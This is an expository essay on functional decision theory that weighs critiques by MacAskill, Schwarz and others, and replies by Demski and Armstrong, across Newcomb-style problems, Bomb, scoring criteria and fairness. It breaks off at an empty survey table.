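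Bentham's Bulldog imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to him until the game began, and who defects. If he defects too, they seem to run the same algorithm, so he should have cooperated. But if he cooperates, they seem to run different algorithms, so he should have defected. The puzzle arises because he lets the players' choices determine whether their algorithms match. Deterministic players with the same procedure and inputs can't choose differently. If the players can choose differently, FDT needs a measure of how similar they are, which it doesn't have.

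### Does the verdict jump?

MacAskill argues that because FDT treats predictors differently from mere correlations, tiny changes can reverse its verdict. In one example, a physical condition makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill presumes that FDT would switch to one-boxing if someone looked at the condition and put the money in by hand, though it seems irrelevant that a person carries out one of the steps. But if FDT two-boxes against the nationality predictor, it should still recommend two-boxing here, because the person is only checking for a trait. In MacAskill's other version, the condition gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor, so at some point a minute physical difference must change what FDT recommends.

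Demski answers that every theory with thresholds has this feature. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change can reverse their ranking. CDT's advice can also switch if we slightly adjust the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal arrangements the agent faces.

His answer works if the values of the acts change gradually. Let w be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's output and matches it, and suppose that otherwise box B has some fixed chance of being full. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

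1,000,000w − 1,000

FDT's recommendation switches between one-boxing and two-boxing at w = 0.1%, where the two are equally good, so an agent who misjudges w slightly loses almost nothing. But if dependence is all or nothing and the agent knows every physical detail, a tiny change in those details could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $999,000 better. MacAskill's objection is serious for that version of the theory. Treating dependence as a matter of degree would avoid the objection, but FDT does not define such degrees.

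### Pragmatic FDT

In his 2026 post, Armstrong stops asking whether two algorithms are really the same. His agent looks for a correspondence, meaning a way of translating between her decision process and some other process. If f is her process, g is the other one and φ is the translation, then

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

In other words, translating an input and running the other process gives the same result as running her own process and translating the output. MacAskill's calculators correspond because φ can simply add or remove the minus sign. The agent decides in four steps:

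1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. She looks for correspondences between her decision process and parts of the world that are likely to be real.
3. For each one, she finds the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also sets the corresponding process. She weights this by the probability that the correspondence is real, and otherwise expects what CDT expects.
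4. She adopts the best policy she has found if it beats CDT's expected utility, and follows CDT if none does.

In the second step, she uses ordinary methods, such as comparing code, trying many inputs to see whether two processes ever diverge, and testing a predictor in randomised trials. The correspondence has to cover only the part of her behaviour that matters to the decision. She two-boxes against the nationality predictor because her decision process doesn't select her nationality. She can ignore the US economy unless someone finds a correspondence she could use. Armstrong accepts that her choice will switch as the predictor improves, since a usable correspondence appears at some point. Her choice may switch back if she becomes able to tell she isn't in the simulation.

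This is a sensible way to treat MacAskill's examples, but it relies heavily on the tests. For a single choice between two acts, one can invent a translation that matches the acts to the outcomes of any two-outcome event, such as a coin toss. Only testing can rule out such a translation, and a test can't make a fixed function give a different output. Experimenters could persuade randomly chosen people to change their minds before the predictor examines them, then check whether its predictions also changed. This would distinguish a predictor who reads reasoning from one who reads genes, but it would show only that people's earlier reasoning affects the predictions. The third step still assumes that choosing a policy also determines what the other process does.

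The comparison with CDT is also incomplete when the agent can see the prediction, because the result depends on when she calculates. If she calculates before looking into the transparent boxes, CDT is worth $11,000 and the best policy is worth $990,010, so she adopts that policy and one-boxes on seeing a full box. If she calculates after seeing that the box is full, CDT is worth $1,001,000, which no policy can beat, so she two-boxes. Armstrong's defence of taking Left in Bomb suggests he wants her to calculate beforehand, but the four steps don't require it.

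Even with an opaque box, CDT's figure depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to one-box against a 99% accurate predictor, she thinks the box is probably full, so two-boxing seems worth $991,000 and one-boxing only $990,000. Under the fourth step, she then returns to CDT. She can avoid this by using the $11,000 that a predictable follower of CDT would expect, but the procedure would have to specify that figure.

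Armstrong acknowledges other limits. The method would fail if a predictor rewarded the agent for choosing her second-best option. Some correspondences may be too hard for her to find, and assuming that she would always find one that existed could lead to a contradiction, for example if there were a correspondence that existed only if she couldn't find it. Agents who differ in their ability to find correspondences will make different choices in the same problem, which Armstrong regards as legitimate.

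### How much this matters for each problem

FDT lacks a theory of counterpossibles, but this does little to make its recommendation in Bomb indefinite, because MacAskill stipulates that the predictor ran a simulation of the agent. If the story also specifies that the simulated agent saw a bomb, any recognizable version of FDT must treat the agent's output and the simulation's output as changing together. A defender therefore can't avoid the recommendation by saying that the theory is unfinished, and Bentham's Bulldog can't use Bomb against FDT while maintaining that the theory recommends nothing there.

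The transparent Newcomb problem is less definite if its statement says only that the predictor is usually right. The figure of $990,010 assumes that the prediction would have been different if the agent's output on seeing a full box had been different. If the predictor looked only at the agent's nationality, FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

Neal doubts that there are cases where only FDT gives the right answer, since he thinks CDT already does so both when the predictor sorts people into categories and when it simulates their thoughts. But a predictor could instead prove what the agent's program will do, and in that case FDT clearly one-boxes while CDT does not. With human agents, the predictor is more likely to have a rough model of their character, which is more detailed than a category but less exact than a simulation. FDT has no way to specify how much such a model's forecast changes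 with the agent's output, which it would need to do to handle these cases.

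## Measuring which theory does better

The main defence of FDT is that people who follow it end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares judge theories by "utility achieved", meaning how much an agent would get on average if she faced a problem repeatedly. In the transparent Newcomb problem we can compare how much money each theory's followers get, but which theory does better depends on which players we include.

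### Three scores for one game

Suppose 1,000 followers of each theory play under Drescher's rule, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group. Of the FDT followers, 990 find box B full, take only that box and get $1,000,000 each. The other 10 find it empty, take both boxes and get $1,000 each. CDT and EDT followers take both boxes whatever they see, so 990 of each group get $1,000 each and the other 10 get $1,001,000 each.

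| Players counted | Average for FDT | Average for CDT, and for EDT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $990,010 | $11,000 | FDT ahead by $979,010 |
| Those who see a full box | $1,000,000 (990 players) | $1,001,000 (10 players) | FDT behind by $1,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 (10 players) | $1,000 (990 players) | None |

Followers of CDT do at least as well as followers of FDT whether the box is full or empty, but they earn far less on average because followers of FDT see a full box 99 times as often. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

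Bomb gives a similar result if the simulated agent sees a bomb. A thousand followers of FDT would pay nothing, while a thousand followers of CDT would pay $100,000 in total. Nobody would burn, because at the error rate MacAskill gives the predictor, we would expect only about one death per trillion trillion players. But if we count only players who see a bomb, every follower of FDT burns and every follower of CDT loses $100.

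### Whose success counts

The average across everyone matters to someone choosing a theory for another person. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a believer in CDT should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They find it strange that parents could want to hide a correct theory of rationality from their children.

MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the best theory for his daughter depends on the world she lives in and on what he knows about it. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes for her and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He adds that no human brain could constantly do the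 calculations any of these theories requires, so rules of thumb would serve her better than all three.

Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. On this test, CDT does better when the box is full. The argument for the test is that an agent who has to choose is already in one particular situation, and she doesn't receive what people who saw something else win.

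A reader of Schwarz's review objected that the situations in which CDT does better can never arise with an infallible predictor, and that with a fallible one they are rarer than the situations in which FDT does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He accepted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he did not think this was the right test, and admitted that he couldn't prove his own was better. The reader's point about rarity doesn't settle which test is right either, because rarity matters only if we are already averaging over situations.

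Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who gives patients a treatment and measures its effects, and traces the disagreement to what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is an act, the experimenter must hold fixed everything that the act can't affect, including the contents of the boxes, and will find that two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If the treatment is a decision theory, which each agent adopts before the predictor examines her, it affects the contents of box B, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing will tend to get $1,000,000.

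This is why neither side accepts the other's score. For someone testing theories, looking only at players with a full box ignores how a theory affects which box its followers get, just as a vaccine trial that compared only hospital patients would ignore everyone the vaccine kept out of hospital. Someone testing acts objects that players with different boxes are in different situations, so comparing their winnings doesn't show which act is better.

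Greene favours testing theories because it is odd to regard rationality as a handicap once we have removed differences in ability, belief and luck. But Greene concedes that someone who cares only about the effects of acts can consistently accept that rational agents end up poorer. Greene's test also starts only when the agent adopts her theory, so if the predictor acted before the agent was born, the result measures the success of whatever produced her, not of her theory. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, and if she died before the agent was born, the test would not count an empty Left box as a benefit of following FDT, although it is one according to FDT.

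### The best plan and the best next step

Prior expected utility gives the same figures for the transparent boxes as the average across everyone, but it applies even to a single agent who plays once. It uses her own probabilities, so she can follow the best plan and still do badly if her beliefs about the predictor are wrong. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that claiming UDT gets the most utility means claiming it gets the most prior expected utility. MacAskill finds it striking that the FDT paper never mentions this criterion. Demski explains that the paper focused on cases where uncertainty about logic makes prior expected utility hard to define.

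Demski's claim is clearest for single-player games in extensive form. Such a game is drawn as a tree, where either chance or the player moves at each branching point and each path ends in a payoff. Points that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and a plan assigns one move to each information set. UDT chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the root of the tree.

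MacAskill objects that the prior favours the wrong sandwich. Suppose the agent initially thinks it 70% likely that she will prefer avocado to hummus, and that her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other sandwich 6. Always eating avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and always eating hummus has an expected value of 7.2. Demski's plan, which is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, even if that is hummus, has an expected value of 10.

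In this tree, planning from the root leads to the same choices as waiting and choosing the best option at each point. This holds in any single-player game where the player remembers what she has done and seen, and her plan doesn't affect the odds of the chance moves. She can then improve her move at one information set without making any other part of the game worse.

The transparent boxes violate the condition about chance, because the player's plan affects the probability that she sees a full box. Planning to two-box on seeing a full box gains her $1,000 if she sees one, but lowers the probability of seeing one from 99% to 1%. Treating the forecast as an earlier move by the player herself would restore ordinary chance moves but violate the condition about memory, because she couldn't tell which of her two moves she was making.

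Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which the two methods give different results even though the player never sees a prediction. Alice receives a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about her but can't see her face, states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice never shows her card, Bob can only say 50%, so she always loses 25 cents. If her plan lets him work out the card, she loses $1 when it is High and nothing when it is Low, an average of 50 cents. Her best plan is therefore never to show her card. But once she holds a Low card, showing it would reduce her loss from 25 cents to nothing. If she is the kind of player who would show a Low card, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose 50 cents on average.

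Someone who requires each choice to be the best one from the point where Alice makes it can say that she now has a Low card, so what would have happened with a High card no longer matters to her choice. Philosophers call this requirement separability. Under separability, an agent's history can't affect a choice unless that history makes a difference to what lies ahead.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers a version of CDT in which the agent follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Her plan dates from Thursday, before the scan, so she one-boxes. If she had not had the peppermint decision to make, her first decision would have been on Saturday, after the scan, and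 she would have two-boxed.

Greene finds a similar problem with the starting point of older theories that evaluate plans. David Gauthier's theory doesn't specify when the agent should evaluate her plan. Edward McClennen's requires her to have made a resolution, so it doesn't help someone who learns of the prediction only after it was made. Christopher Meacham's uses the probabilities she would have had before receiving any evidence. If the predictor made its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, she must consider how likely it would have seemed, without any evidence, that she was living before that moment. If that probability is below about 0.1%, his theory implies that she should two-box even against a nearly perfect predictor. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this problem, because its recommendations are based on what depends on the output of her decision function, not on when she made her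 plan.

FDT does not depend on the peppermint, but it violates separability too. An agent in front of a full box takes into account what she would have got from an empty one. She also needs to know which possibilities to include. Demski answers that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents predictably get into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He admits that MacAskill describes Bomb from the viewpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, but argues that we may count the other outcomes because the description refers to them. The description does refer to them, since MacAskill supplies both the predictor's rule and its error rate, but this doesn't show that an agent who knows how things turned out must still care about the alternatives.

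### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to settle the question empirically with a computer simulation. In it, 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT, played the transparent Newcomb problem under Drescher's rule with a 99% accurate predictor. Box A held 1,000 units and box B held 10,000 or nothing. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also randomly reassigned the decision theory of 0.1% of the agents.

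An FDT agent earns an average of 9,910 per round in this game, and a CDT agent earns 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when every agent started with CDT.

Topper then randomised the sums and the predictor's accuracy, keeping the accuracy above 50%. FDT quickly took over in three of the first six runs. It doesn't always have an advantage, because if box A holds L and box B can hold H, FDT recommends one-boxing only when the predictor's accuracy is above

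H / (2H − L)

The threshold is about 53% for the original sums, but 91% if box A holds 9,000. Below it, followers of FDT also take both boxes, so the two types earn the same.

In another game, Topper's agents played one-off prisoner's dilemmas after receiving a signal of their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and unconditional cooperators, the FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. In a number-guessing game, CDT agents survived alongside FDT agents and made up about 22% of the population.

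These results follow from the simulation's assumptions. Selecting by earnings counts every agent's winnings, so the simulation already assumes that the average across all agents is the right score. A critic who prefers another score has no reason to change their mind. FDT's advantage also depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor instead filled box B for agents who would two-box on seeing it full, FDT would recommend two-boxing, and the two types would earn the same.

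Schwarz argues that evolution could produce the same behaviour without FDT, by changing what agents want. A follower of CDT who cares about her fellow prisoner will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks this situation practically never arises in a world like ours. Topper thinks it is common in another form, because people give better treatment to those who seem trustworthy, and can judge trustworthiness better than chance.

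### Restricting the contest to fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory beats all others in every problem. In their example, a predictor rewards only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They had been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

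This rules out an environment that Schwarz describes, in which someone offers followers of FDT only bad options and followers of CDT great ones. An engineer who expected such an environment would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. But the environment doesn't count against FDT in particular, because one could design a similar environment to punish followers of any theory.

A case called Newcomb's Revenge is harder to dismiss. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque one, as in the original problem. The demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would two-box and nothing if she would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in this new case. If the demon is right about them, followers of CDT get $1,001,000 and followers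 of FDT get $1,000.

Schwarz sees no way to tell which of the two problems an agent is more likely to face. If both predictors are infallible, being a one-boxer gains her $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs her $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. It is therefore an advantage only if her chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge is below about 49.97%.

An updateless agent could take this into account. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge predicts her output in Newcomb's problem, so if her prior made Newcomb's Revenge the more likely problem, she would two-box in both. The case therefore shows that the advice to one-box depends on which problems she thought she might face, not that she fails to maximise prior expected utility. One reader replied to Schwarz that life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem, in which people reward trustworthiness, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz doubted that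 such situations are so common, because real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another.

Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to consider it less fair than the original, since the demon rewards people for a disposition in both cases. The transparent boxes make it difficult to call one problem fair and the other unfair. A two-boxer who sees an empty box gets only $1,000 because of what she would have done with a full one. Calling this fair requires treating the full-box and empty-box situations as parts of a single problem, as FDT does. A follower of CDT regards them as separate choices.

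In his referee report, Schwarz objects more generally that the notion of fairness is "tailored to FDT". The manuscript he reviewed defined a fair problem as one whose outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual" behaviour in it. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is the kind that matters to CDT, even Newcomb's original problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that followers of FDT do get more in many fair problems on some reading of the definition, but he knows of no independent reason to adopt that reading.

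Greene proposes a more neutral condition, that the rules for rewarding and punishing agents must not refer to the theory the agents follow. This excludes the predictor that rewards alphabetical decision theory and the environment that punishes FDT. But it allows Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon in that problem looks only for an act, not for a theory. Greene also requires that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking power, and suspects that no theory is best in every test that meets all these conditions.

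Yudkowsky and Soares describe a further problem in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their follower of FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule refers only to acts, yet Fiona always loses and followers of other theories may not. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT follower who faces a copy of himself, but they don't know how to convert problems this way in general. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021), Skalse gives a schema for constructing a problem case for any decision theory, and argues that no theory can do at least as well as every other in all fair problems.

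Schwarz's Procreation case also depends on who resembles whom. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably never have existed, so FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT with the same father exists anyway, stays childless and has a much better life.

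Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories in the prisoner's dilemma by giving each prisoner a twin who reasons as she does. The matching comparison here would give each son a father who shares his theory. Followers of CDT would then tend not to exist, and FDT would do better only if we included sons who were never born and scored them below miserable ones. A reader objected that the story can't be strictly true of every generation, since the first father would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection between father and son to be only probable, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case.

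### Losing money by choice

Some problem will favour almost any theory, so Oesterheld and Conitzer instead test whether an agent will give away money she could have kept. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can say that she never had a chance at the $1,000,000, but she can't use this defence in their Adversarial Offer, where she could have kept her money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. A box that the buyer chooses therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying one loses him 25 cents on average.

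A follower of CDT buys a box anyway. He knows that the seller left at most one box empty, so the probabilities he assigns to each box containing money must add up to at least 1, and he must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Since his choice can't change the contents, he values that box at $1.50 or more. Once he has paid, he realises that the box is probably empty.

The loss becomes certain if he can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. The seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, he foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

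The argument assumes that he can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday, or randomise in a way the seller can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave and make an average profit of 5.5 cents. If he has a coin, she can empty the boxes if she sees him toss it, which gives a follower of CDT a reason not to use it. They also mention a modified CDT, in which the buyer considers a range of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them. He would then refuse both boxes but still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

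This is a stronger objection to CDT than the comparison of winnings, because the buyer could have kept his money whatever the seller had predicted. But it doesn't favour FDT over EDT, since followers of EDT also refuse the boxes. It also doesn't support one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a follower of EDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before she looks, but would two-box afterwards. They think she can defend the change because she has seen the contents. The buyer in their example learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday that could justify his change.

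## What a counterexample can show

People can't use winnings to choose between the theories unless they agree whose winnings to count, so much of the debate relies on particular cases. A critic describes a situation, works out what FDT recommends there, and asks readers to agree that nobody should do it. But the situation may be impossible, the description may be incomplete, or FDT may recommend nothing.

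### Sorting the cases

| What checking the case reveals | Example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor could fit the description | A contrary agent who can see an infallible forecast | No theory |
| The description omits something that affects the answer | Bomb, without saying what the simulated agent sees | No theory, until someone fills the gap |
| The description is complete, but FDT gives no answer | A predictor with only a rough model of the agent's character | FDT's claim to be a complete theory |
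| FDT gives an answer that critics reject | Bomb*, where the agent sees the bomb and the prediction is about that situation | FDT, for people who share the premise behind the rejection |

An impossible case can't count against a theory, because nobody who follows the theory could ever be in it. But a frustrating case is easy to mistake for an impossible one. Slezak (1998) argued in *Rational Decision Theory* that even the original Newcomb's problem is a disguised liar paradox, and that this explains why nearly thirty years of discussion had not settled it. To make the resemblance clearer, he imagined a predictor that puts $1,000,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the player not to choose. If she leans towards box X, the money is probably in box Y, but if she switches to Y, the predictor has probably foreseen that too.

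The player's reasoning keeps switching between the boxes, but the predictor has no difficulty. If it is right about her 95% of the time whichever box she picks, FDT values each box at $50,000. If she can choose by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, she wins half the time. The game is therefore possible, although she can't profit by second-guessing the predictor. A contrary agent who sees the forecast is a different case, because she would make any forecast false.

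A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* calls thought experiments like that one "frame breaking". The commenter thinks they are of little use for judging the theory whose assumptions they break, though they may help someone devise a theory that can handle them.

If a story is incomplete, a critic can take FDT's recommendation from one version of it and the horrifying outcome from another. Another commenter on the same post accuses MacAskill of doing this in Bomb, by working out FDT's answer to a problem with no note and applying it to an agent who has read one. According to this commenter, FDT recommends Right in almost every version of the problem that allows for a note. A fair test has to use the same complete story for both the recommendation and the objection to it. This defence no longer applies once the critic completes the story, as Bomb*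 does.

If the story is complete and FDT still gives no answer, the theory is at fault. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a theory that recommends nothing can't get anyone more utility. He is right about the cases where FDT gives no answer, and its defenders shouldn't count those as successes.

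In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski replies that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate. He understands "FDT" as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and points to UDT as a more concrete member that gives definite recommendations in single-player games. But UDT also recommends Left if the simulated agent saw a bomb, so a defender who uses UDT to answer the objection that FDT doesn't say what to do has to defend that recommendation.

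Even when FDT's recommendation is definite, refuting the theory also requires the premise that following the recommendation would be irrational. A critic can derive this premise from a general principle such as Guaranteed Payoffs, but must then accept the principle's other consequences, including that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her money. Alternatively, the critic can rely directly on the judgement that nobody should take Left in Bomb.

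One commenter on MacAskill's critique doesn't share that judgement, and reports an intuition in favour of Left, comparing it to nuclear deterrence. A country may gain nothing by retaliating once the missiles are in the air, but it can't deter an attack if it would never retaliate. For this commenter, Bomb illustrates what FDT implies but gives no reason to abandon it.

### Must a problem explain how agents get into it?

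Demski's rule about a problem's "construction" has two requirements, one easier to accept than the other. Whoever states a problem must have in mind a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and we must judge agents by how well they handle the whole procedure.

Asking for a procedure is reasonable, because trying to carry it out would reveal whether the case is impossible or incomplete. An experimenter building the transparent boxes would have to decide what the predictor forecasts and how it handles contrary players. Demski accepts that a procedure may break down for followers of certain theories. He thinks this can be to a theory's credit, since its followers can then never be in that situation.

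Bomb satisfies this demand. MacAskill supplies the predictor's rule and its error rate, and once someone specifies what the simulated agent sees, an experimenter could in principle follow the instructions. On average, she would have to test a trillion trillion followers of FDT to find one facing a bomb, whereas almost every follower of CDT would face one. If she planted the bomb herself to save time, the agent would have a false belief about how it got there, and this would be a different problem. A defender of FDT therefore can't use Demski's rule to dismiss Bomb as badly posed.

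The other demand, to judge agents across the whole procedure, assumes what critics of FDT deny. MacAskill asks what an agent should do once she has seen the bomb. Demski answers that she should take Left, because a strategy should give this outcome only a trillion-trillionth of the weight. But the case was meant to test whether that weighting is still appropriate after she has seen the bomb.

Demski also argues that orthodox decision theory supports his view. In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent lists the possible states of the world and what each act would yield in each state. If the only state is "there is a bomb in Left", Right is best, but the problem no longer includes the predictor. Demski says that to represent the predictor, we have to use the probabilities from before the agent looked, and then Left is best.

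This works if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". A follower of CDT would instead use "there is a bomb" and "there is no bomb", and after looking would give "there is a bomb" a probability of 1. Savage's framework doesn't determine which set of states she should use, so it can't settle the dispute.

Demski's rule gives the usual advice in ordinary decisions, even when the situation is rare. For example, a doctor whose patient has a one-in-a-million reaction to a drug treats the reaction. The rule recommends this too, because the best policy is to treat such reactions when they occur. It would give different advice only if something like a predictor had chosen which patients to send according to how the doctor would treat them.

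The rule doesn't protect FDT from every objection, so it isn't a refusal to answer. In Bentham's Bulldog's story about the severed leg, followers of FDT predictably reach the unwelcome choice, so a defender can't dismiss the verdict as improbable.

### Judging the act or the policy

MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders and critics are often judging different things. Moral philosophers distinguish evaluating acts from evaluating characters, rules or dispositions. They also distinguish a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. In chess, for example, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and would do better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

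MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so he finds it odd that the FDT paper compares FDT with them as a rival.

MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which applies the causal standard to everything separately. The right act and the right disposition are each the one that causes the best results, but the right disposition need not produce the right act. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example if the players will meet again or if other people can recognise cooperators. MacAskill denies that this makes the same thing both rational and irrational, because the act of cooperating is irrational while the disposition to cooperate is rational.

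Under global CDT, an agent in front of two full transparent boxes should take both, but it would have been better if she had become a committed one-boxer before the predictor examined her. Bentham's Bulldog takes the same view of blackmail. He agrees that it is better to be someone who never pays, but thinks paying $100 is rational once a blackmailer is threatening to ruin you. He says it is no surprise that irrational people do better in a situation that rewards people for being irrational.

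This conflict also arises in other puzzles. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her ill for a day. By that afternoon she will already have the money, so she will have no reason to drink the toxin. If she realises this in advance, she may be unable to form the intention. *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an essay from the collection in which Andreou connects this puzzle to Newcomb's and asks whether it can ever be rationally permissible to choose an option one knows for certain to be the worst available.

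The toxin puzzle suggests a difficulty for global CDT. An agent who is convinced that one-boxing is irrational, and who always does what she thinks rational, will not one-box, and a good predictor will know this. To keep the profitable disposition to one-box, she has to be willing to act against her own judgement or avoid thinking about it. MacAskill accepts something like this when he suggests that people who keep promises without working out the consequences each time may do more good than those who do.

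Demski replies that FDT fits into MacAskill's scheme, because the output of an algorithm for a given input is among the things we can evaluate. He claims that "Left" would then be the best output in Bomb even under global CDT, provided that intervening on the output also affects the predictor's copy of the algorithm. In the causal sense MacAskill has in mind, it doesn't. If the predictor died before the agent was born, nothing about the agent, including her disposition, could have caused the predictor not to put a bomb in Left. Global CDT therefore gives her no reason even to be the kind of person who takes Left. It can support FDT-like dispositions only if she acquires them in time to influence the prediction.

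Demski also rejects the separation itself, as he rejects the idea that a rational policy can include irrational decisions. Readers who agree with him will see global CDT as a description of the problem, while those who disagree will see it as a solution.

The July 2026 proposal to recast FDT as a theory of commitment would limit decision theory to the question of which acts are rational. A separate "commitment theory" would cover which acts an agent should bind her later self to perform, even if they will then be irrational. The proposal recommends one very general commitment, which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. An agent who has made this commitment and then sees the bomb can agree with MacAskill that Right is the rational choice. She takes Left anyway because she is unwilling to betray her earlier self.

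This commitment is meant to cover situations the agent never anticipated, which is an advantage over dispositions she formed with particular situations in mind. According to the proposal, it is also beneficial by definition. As with any precommitment, a follower of CDT could agree with this only for predictions that nobody has made yet. But hardly anyone has already been the subject of such a detailed prediction, according to the proposal. That is a good answer for everyday life, but the agent in Bomb has already been the subject of one.

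If FDT's defenders accepted the proposal, Bomb would stop being a counterexample to their view, because they would no longer claim that taking Left is rational. They would instead have to show that people can bind themselves this firmly, which is an empirical question under the proposal. They would also have to give up a central claim of the 2017 paper, that FDT is a better theory of rational choice than CDT.

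### Stakes and wording

If the case against FDT relies on a judgement about Bomb, features of the story unrelated to the theory may influence that judgement. Armstrong complains that lopsided stakes frighten people into choosing the safe option. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable.

Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and simulates the agent seeing a fine in Left. If she would take Left on seeing the fine, she pays $1,000 in 1% of games, for an average of $10. If she would take Right, she pays $100 in 99% of games, for an average of $99. FDT recommends Left if the error rate is below 1/11, or about 9%.

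When she sees the fine, taking Left costs her $1,000 and taking Right costs $100. Losing an extra $900 is much easier to imagine than burning to death, and most people understand a 1% chance better than one in a trillion trillion. But she still knowingly takes the worse option. Someone who thinks Left is reasonable here but absurd in Bomb is reacting at least partly to the size of the loss. If they think Left is wrong in both cases, their objection doesn't depend on how horrible the outcome in Bomb is.

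Bentham's Bulldog describes taking Left as setting yourself on fire for no benefit, and says that defenders of FDT have called this unfair. He replies that when the agent acts, she knows exactly what benefits will follow, and there are none. This is accurate if we are judging the act, but if we are judging the policy, the benefit is the $100 she would almost certainly have saved. The phrase "for no benefit" therefore assumes an answer to whether we should judge the act or the policy, as does calling Right a betrayal of her earlier self.

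### How opinion divides

Surveys can show how widely people share a judgement, and experiments can show how easily it changes. The available figures are about Newcomb's original problem, in which the agent can't see the prediction, not transparent boxes or Parfit's hitchhiker.

The largest source on philosophers' views is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the overall answers, and a blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks them down by specialism. For other people's views, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new experiments and summarises three earlier studies.

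| Respondents | Number | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|---|
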